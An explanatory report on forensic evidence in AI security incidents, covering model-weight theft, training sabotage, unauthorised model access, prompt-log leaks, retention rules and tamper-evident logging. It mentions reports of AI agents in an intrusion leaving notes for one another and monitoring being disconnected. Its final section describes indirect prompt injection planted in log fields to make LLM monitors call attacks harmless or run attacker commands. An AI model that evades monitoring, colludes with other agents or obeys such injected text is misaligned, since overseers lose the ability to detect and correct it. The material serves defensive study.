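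The reported size of the theft depends on the source. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged more than 500 files, half the number of files reported later. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence of more than 2,000 pages. It also reports evidence that, after signing the statement about deleting the stolen material, Ding downloaded it to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

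Upload records can prove that someone copied a file, but usually not why. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The jury also convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage, but the judge threw those out in August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The seven trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned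 over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Sabotage of training at two Chinese companies

An insider can also damage a model without taking anything. In 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), accusing him of altering code to disrupt the company's model training, according to Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. A court later found that he had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages, according to UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*.

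Tian has since admitted interfering with other people's training to free computing power. In accounts of his interview with Bloomberg, UDN reports that he wanted the capacity for other researchers, while am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* reports that he wanted it for himself. ByteDance denied online claims that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars, and said it had affected only one team's research project.

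None of these reports describes the records that exposed Tian. An investigator in such a case could check who made each code change and compare the times of the changes with the times when training runs failed. The system that assigns processors to jobs would also record who used them after each failure. Using them would be weak evidence on its own, since anyone with a job in the queue might benefit from a failure.

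Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026) describes a Beijing criminal case in which access records played a clearer part. In July and August 2024 a company told an engineer named Wang and his colleagues three times to move their data to a new group of servers, after which they would lose permission to use the old ones. On 3 September Wang signed in to the old servers with his old password, which still worked. He used the highest administrator rights to order the forced deletion of another department's files, then went home.

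The deletion ran for 17 hours before maintenance staff noticed and stopped it, and it destroyed 89 terabytes of training material and models. At a steady rate that is about 5 terabytes an hour, so an alert in the first hour could have saved most of the data. The company could have closed the old accounts, or at least set a fixed rule to report any sign-in by Wang's department after the move, and neither step would have required a behaviour baseline.

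Wang said he had thought the data were useless. Prosecutors used his messages to another engineer to show that he wanted to make room for that engineer's model and run it on the company's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal.

### The reported access to Claude Mythos Preview

Much less is certain about a case from April 2026. Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private Discord channel had accessed Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners because the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and had found no sign that the activity went beyond that environment, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

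The other details come from Bloomberg's source. Bloomberg checked the source's account against screenshots and a live demonstration, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The group reportedly got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, using the access of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from the AI training startup Mercor. In April, Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off their access, according to VKTR.

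According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the group built simple websites and avoided security tasks so that Anthropic would not notice. If so, a monitor looking for cyberattacks in the prompts would probably have found nothing. A behaviour baseline would also have been of little use on the model's first day, when nobody had any history with it.

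A list of the accounts allowed to use the model, and an alert for calls from any other account, would have been more useful. If the contractor's account was on that list, an analyst could still have looked for several people using it at the same time from different addresses. Wrong guesses at the model's location might also have left a run of refused requests. Some of these records could have been in the vendor's logs, so Anthropic may have needed the vendor's help to find them.

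### Who replaced the model file?

Even a complete record of an action identifies only an account, and an investigator still has to connect that account to a person. Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series* gives a hypothetical example in which an attacker named Mallory replaces the model file of Husky AI, a small image classifier, with a backdoored one, then denies having done it.

The author set up auditd, a Linux program that records access to chosen files, then copied the model file as a test. The resulting record includes these fields:

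| Field | Value | What an investigator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20:09:44 | When it happened, if the machine's clock was right |
| Command | `cp`, with the destination `/tmp/exfil` | Someone ran a command to copy the model |
| Type of access | Read-only, successful | This step did not change the model |
| Account | ubuntu | Which account ran the command |
| Session | 108314 | Which sign-in to examine next |

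This record would be evidence of theft, but not of the replacement that Mallory denies. An investigator would need a record of someone writing to the file or moving another file into its place to prove the replacement. Hashes of the model from before and after would confirm that the contents had changed.

The account is a weak point too, because "ubuntu" is the default name on many Linux cloud servers and a whole team may use it. The session number can lead to a sign-in record with a network address and perhaps the key the person used. If that key was stored only on Mallory's laptop, the case against Mallory is much stronger. But someone else could have stolen the key or used the laptop while it was unlocked, just as a colleague used Ding's badge. Google needed the entrance video to see who was holding the badge.

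Giving every engineer a personal account would remove much of this doubt. Linux audit records also keep the account someone first signed in with, even if they later switch to an administrator account. In the Husky AI record, that first account is also "ubuntu".

A small setup mistake can leave an investigator with no record. The audit command in the post watches a folder called "huksyai", but the model is in "huskyai", so anyone who copied the command exactly would not be watching the model. After setting up a new rule, a team should open the model file and check that an entry appears.

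## Privacy, retention and tampering

A log that helps detect attacks can also be worth stealing. An access log like Husky AI's contains little besides accounts and times, but a log of prompts can contain a company's contracts, its customers' medical questions and passwords pasted into a chat.

### Prompt logs that anyone could read

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Its researchers found it within minutes by listing about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses and noticing two unusual open ports. One table had over a million log entries, with users' chats, API keys and details of internal systems in plain text. The database also gave visitors full control, so an intruder might have been able to change or delete records.

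Researchers have found other exposed stores since then, some of them much larger:

| Service | What outsiders could read | How long |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 1 million log entries, dating from 6 January 2025 | Unknown; closed promptly after Wiz reported it |
| Chat & Ask AI, a phone app | About 300 million messages from 25 million users | Unknown; closed within hours of a report on 20 January 2026 |
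| Bondu, which makes AI toys | Over 50,000 chats with children, plus names and birth dates | Unknown; closed quickly after a report |
| 302.ai, which resells access to many models | Over 144,000 chat logs among 17.6 million files | Found on 2 August 2026; seen closed on 8 September |

The app Chat & Ask AI passed its users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but kept its own copies, as Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak* explains. Any promises those companies made about deleting prompts did not cover the app's database. The researcher who found the leak scanned 200 iPhone apps and found the same fault in 103 of them, according to Xakep's *Приватные чаты пользователей приложения Chat & Ask AI попали в открытый доступ* (2026).

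Anyone with a Gmail account could sign in to the page that held Bondu's chats. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that the company found no evidence of misuse beyond the researchers' own access. The strength of that finding depends on whether Bondu logged who opened the page, so systems that store prompts should also record who accesses them. For 302.ai, Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* also found no evidence that criminals had copied the data, but outside researchers would not normally see the company's access records. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* says it is unlikely that anyone will ever learn whether somebody else accessed the files before the researchers did.

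### Why investigators want old records

Deleting prompts prevents a company from leaking them later, but investigators often need old records because attacks come to light late. Google found Linwei Ding's first uploads about 19 months after they began, and Anthropic found Claude's false police tip after 72 days. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, while the EU AI Act will set a minimum retention period of six months for the logs of high-risk systems.

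Model providers usually keep logs for a short time. OpenAI, for example, keeps logs of API use, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days by default. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary.

When a user deletes a conversation in one of Anthropic's chat products for organisations, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. If its classifiers have flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. This saves the evidence investigators are most likely to want, but only if the classifiers flagged the attack. An attacker whose questions all looked ordinary could delete the chats, and Anthropic would then erase the evidence.

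### The court order to keep deleted chats

A *legal hold* suspends normal deletion because a court or an opponent in a lawsuit may need the records. In the best-known example for AI logs, The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles.

In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. On 13 May, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

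That duty has mostly ended. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) lets OpenAI resume normal deletion as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also keep saving the logs of accounts linked to a list of news websites, wherever the requests come from. The order gives no end date for either duty. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the data the Times still wants kept date from April to September 2025. Some users outside Europe may therefore have deleted a chat that summer without knowing OpenAI still had a copy.

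In January 2026 a district judge also upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). Wang ordered it to hand over another 88 million in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

In July the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and therefore had to replace over a million of the 20 million chats in the sample. They also allege that OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting or compressing them, and that it had compressed tens of billions of chats into a form nobody could search. OpenAI denies breaking the order or misrepresenting what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions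 Bid In News Copyright MDL*). Its spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*).

If investigators select records but leave them in a system that deletes on schedule, some may be gone before anyone reads them. Investigators should copy the records out on the day they select them. Compressed records are of little use in an emergency if it takes weeks to make them searchable.

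### The demand for records of the Hugging Face breach

On 3 August 2026 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face intrusion. Their letter lists 11 categories of records, including everything about the intrusion, how OpenAI discovered it, the unreleased model, the notes that agents left for one another and any earlier unauthorised access by OpenAI's agents. They warned that a court could penalise OpenAI for destroying evidence if a lawsuit followed, though the letter is not a court order. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena.

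On this timeline, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had five days left to save records from 9 July, when the intrusion began. Records from late May, when an OpenAI team first noticed agents leaving messages, would already have been gone for over a month. A company should suspend deletion as soon as it learns of a serious incident, because it may lose the early evidence if it waits for an official letter.

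### What "zero data retention" covers

Some business customers have a *zero data retention* contract, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic still makes exceptions to comply with the law and combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Its staff might therefore have a record that a classifier flagged a request without having the request itself.

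The contract also covers only some products. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists certain APIs, including the main one for sending messages to Claude, and Claude Code when a company uses it with a commercial account. The contract does not cover free or personal subscriptions. A separate feed of account activity keeps its data for six years.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has made a further exception for its most capable models, those in the Mythos class. Organisations with zero retention must accept 30 days of storage to use them. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, OpenAI still allows approved customers zero retention, and a new system called Private Safety Processing checks related requests for harmful patterns. The text stays on the customer's own machines or under encryption keys the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only limited safety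 signals.

OpenAI's design protects an honest customer's data well, but if the customer is the attacker, they control the evidence against them. Anthropic's rule avoids this problem for 30 days but creates another store of sensitive prompts.

Neither contract binds the other companies that handle a request. Some of Moore's planted credentials leaked from prompts he had sent with an instruction not to store them. A customer with zero retention also has to keep its own logs, because the provider will have few records to share if the customer discovers a stolen key two months later.

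### What each compromise still lets an investigator answer

Suppose an insurance company learns in June that a thief used one of its API keys in March. The investigator wants to know exactly when the thief used the key, whether the thief sent a prompt that other companies have reported, and whose details were in the model's answers. The first four rows assume that the company also kept a year of metadata, meaning times, accounts and network addresses.

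| What the company kept | When did the thief use the key? | Did the thief send the reported prompt? | Whose details were in the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted text | Yes | Probably | No, only what kinds of details |
| Keyed hashes of the text | Yes | Only if it was an exact copy | No |
| Full text for 30 days | Yes | No | No |
| Encrypted text, with a log of who reads it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
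| Daily totals only | No, only the days on which use rose | No | No |

The quality of redaction depends on the software that does it. OpenAI's AI tool made over 19 billion redactions in the 20 million chats, or roughly 1,000 per chat. The judge called the result "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions a month later. A security team that redacts logs as it writes them can't redo the redaction, because it has no originals.

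*Keyed hashes* can also replace account names. An analyst can then see that one account sent 900 requests without learning whose it is. If the company changes the key every month and destroys the old one, someone who steals the logs can't track anyone for longer than a month. The analyst has the same limit, and would see three unrelated accounts if one attacker copied a model slowly from March to May.

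*Short retention of text* works best for attacks that the company notices quickly. In this example it noticed too late, but the metadata still show which key to cancel and which systems the thief reached.

*Encryption with logged access* keeps the most evidence. A separate service holds the decryption key. An investigator has to give a reason before reading a prompt, and the service records who read what. If DeepSeek had encrypted its logs this way, a visitor to the open database would have seen only scrambled text. However, the company still has all the text, so a court can order it to decrypt and hand over the chats. A dishonest investigator can also make up a reason to read them.

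*Aggregate statistics* reveal the least about users, but they can still expose one person's activity. If a department of 20 people sent 312 prompts about sick leave, and the total for 19 of them is 300, the remaining person sent 12. A company can hide totals for small groups or add random noise to them, but this could also hide a single thief's activity.

### A hash chain on three records

An intruder may want to change the logs instead of reading them. A *hash chain* makes such changes detectable by including the previous record's hash in the calculation of the next one:

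hash of record *n* = H(hash of record *n* − 1, contents of record *n*)

Here H is the hash function. For a small example, let H add the previous hash to the number in the record, multiply by seven and keep the last two digits. The three records show how many model files an account opened in each of three hours:

| Record | Files opened | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 7 × (0 + 12) = 84 | 84 |
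| 2 | 60 | 7 × (84 + 60) = 1,008 | 08 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 × (8 + 5) = 91 | 91 |

Suppose a thief changes the 60 to a 6. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets 7 × (84 + 6) = 630, whose last two digits, 30, don't match the stored 08. If the thief also replaces the 08 with 30, the third record fails the check instead, because 7 × (30 + 5) = 245 gives 45, not the stored 91. Deleting the second record doesn't work either, because the third would give 7 × (84 + 5) = 623, or 23, instead of 91.

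An attacker could easily defeat this toy function, because changing 60 to 160 would leave every hash the same. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same hash.

A thief who can write to the whole log can also replace the whole chain. The hashes 84, 30 and 45 agree with the false records 12, 6 and 5. To detect the change, someone must have kept a copy of the original last hash, 91, where the thief couldn't reach it. That copy would also reveal that a thief had cut off the last record, which otherwise leaves a shorter but valid chain. If the company copies the latest hash to another system every hour, a thief can secretly rewrite only the records added since the last copy.

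A chain also doesn't show whether a record was true when the system wrote it. If an intruder has already taken over the logging program and makes it write 6 when the account opened 60 files, the false record will still pass the chain's check. The chain can't reveal events that nobody recorded, either. The attorneys general quote a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests of OpenAI's models. The first record after such a gap would link to the last one before it, so the chain would show no error. The logging program can make gaps visible by writing a record every minute even when nothing happens, so that an analyst can see when it stopped.

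### Storage the intruder can't change

A hash chain reveals damage but doesn't repair it. To keep the original records, a company can send them immediately to *append-only storage*, which accepts new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date.

Log storage should be outside the reach of the system it records. An agent that takes over a server should gain, at most, permission to add records. The storage should also have different administrators, because an engineer with full rights over both the model files and the logs could steal the model and edit the logs to hide the theft. An intruder on the server can still send false records or stop sending them, but can't alter those from before the break-in, which are often the most useful because they show how the intruder got in.

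Append-only storage conflicts with a user's request for deletion. A company can resolve this by encrypting each user's text with a separate key, putting only the encrypted text in the storage and keeping the keys elsewhere. When a user asks for deletion, the company destroys that user's key, and nobody can read the text any more. The hash chain still works if the company calculated the hashes from the encrypted text. A legal hold would have to cover the keys too, because the stored text is unreadable without them.

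### Text that attackers write for the log's reader

An attacker can put text in a log without breaking into it, because servers record text that visitors choose, including the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. If a language model later reads the log, an attacker can use these fields for indirect prompt injection, for instance to make the model classify an attack as harmless. Hash chains and append-only storage don't prevent this, because the record is an accurate copy of what the attacker sent.

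Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested four ways of presenting logs to GPT-4o mini. They added four kinds of misleading text to 120 simulated attack records and asked the model to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response. The misleading text succeeded if, for example, the model labelled an attack harmless, left it out of the summary or advised doing nothing.

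| Defence | Average success | Best attack on classification | Best attack on summaries | Best attack on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Label the fields as untrusted data | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Labels, plus a filter for suspicious phrases | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Labels, plus a fixed set of permitted answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include two kinds of text that seldom or never worked, which a competent attacker would avoid. Against summaries, the best attack still succeeded more than a third of the time under either of the two strongest defences. In most of the successful attacks on undefended summaries, the model omitted or played down the attack it should have reported, so searching the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of them.

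GPT-4o mini is an old model, and newer ones may do better. Harsh Shah's *LogJack* (2026) tested eight models in April 2026 as agents that read cloud logs and could run commands. When the agents were told to investigate and fix problems, they ran the attacker's exact command in between 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). An added instruction not to carry out any fixes cut the rate to under 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran the command in 30% of trials.

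The three prompt injection filters that Shah could test on the logs each caught at most one of the 32 attack texts, although they recognised the same texts outside a log. The surrounding timestamps and error messages apparently made the attacks look like normal maintenance notes. Llama also ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials on harmless logs, such as old incident reports that described completed repairs.

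Shah recommends giving such agents read-only tools where possible and requiring a person to approve any change. A read-only agent can't run an attacker's command, but its summary can still omit the attack. Fixed rules that run outside the model, such as an alert when someone turns off logging, avoid that problem.
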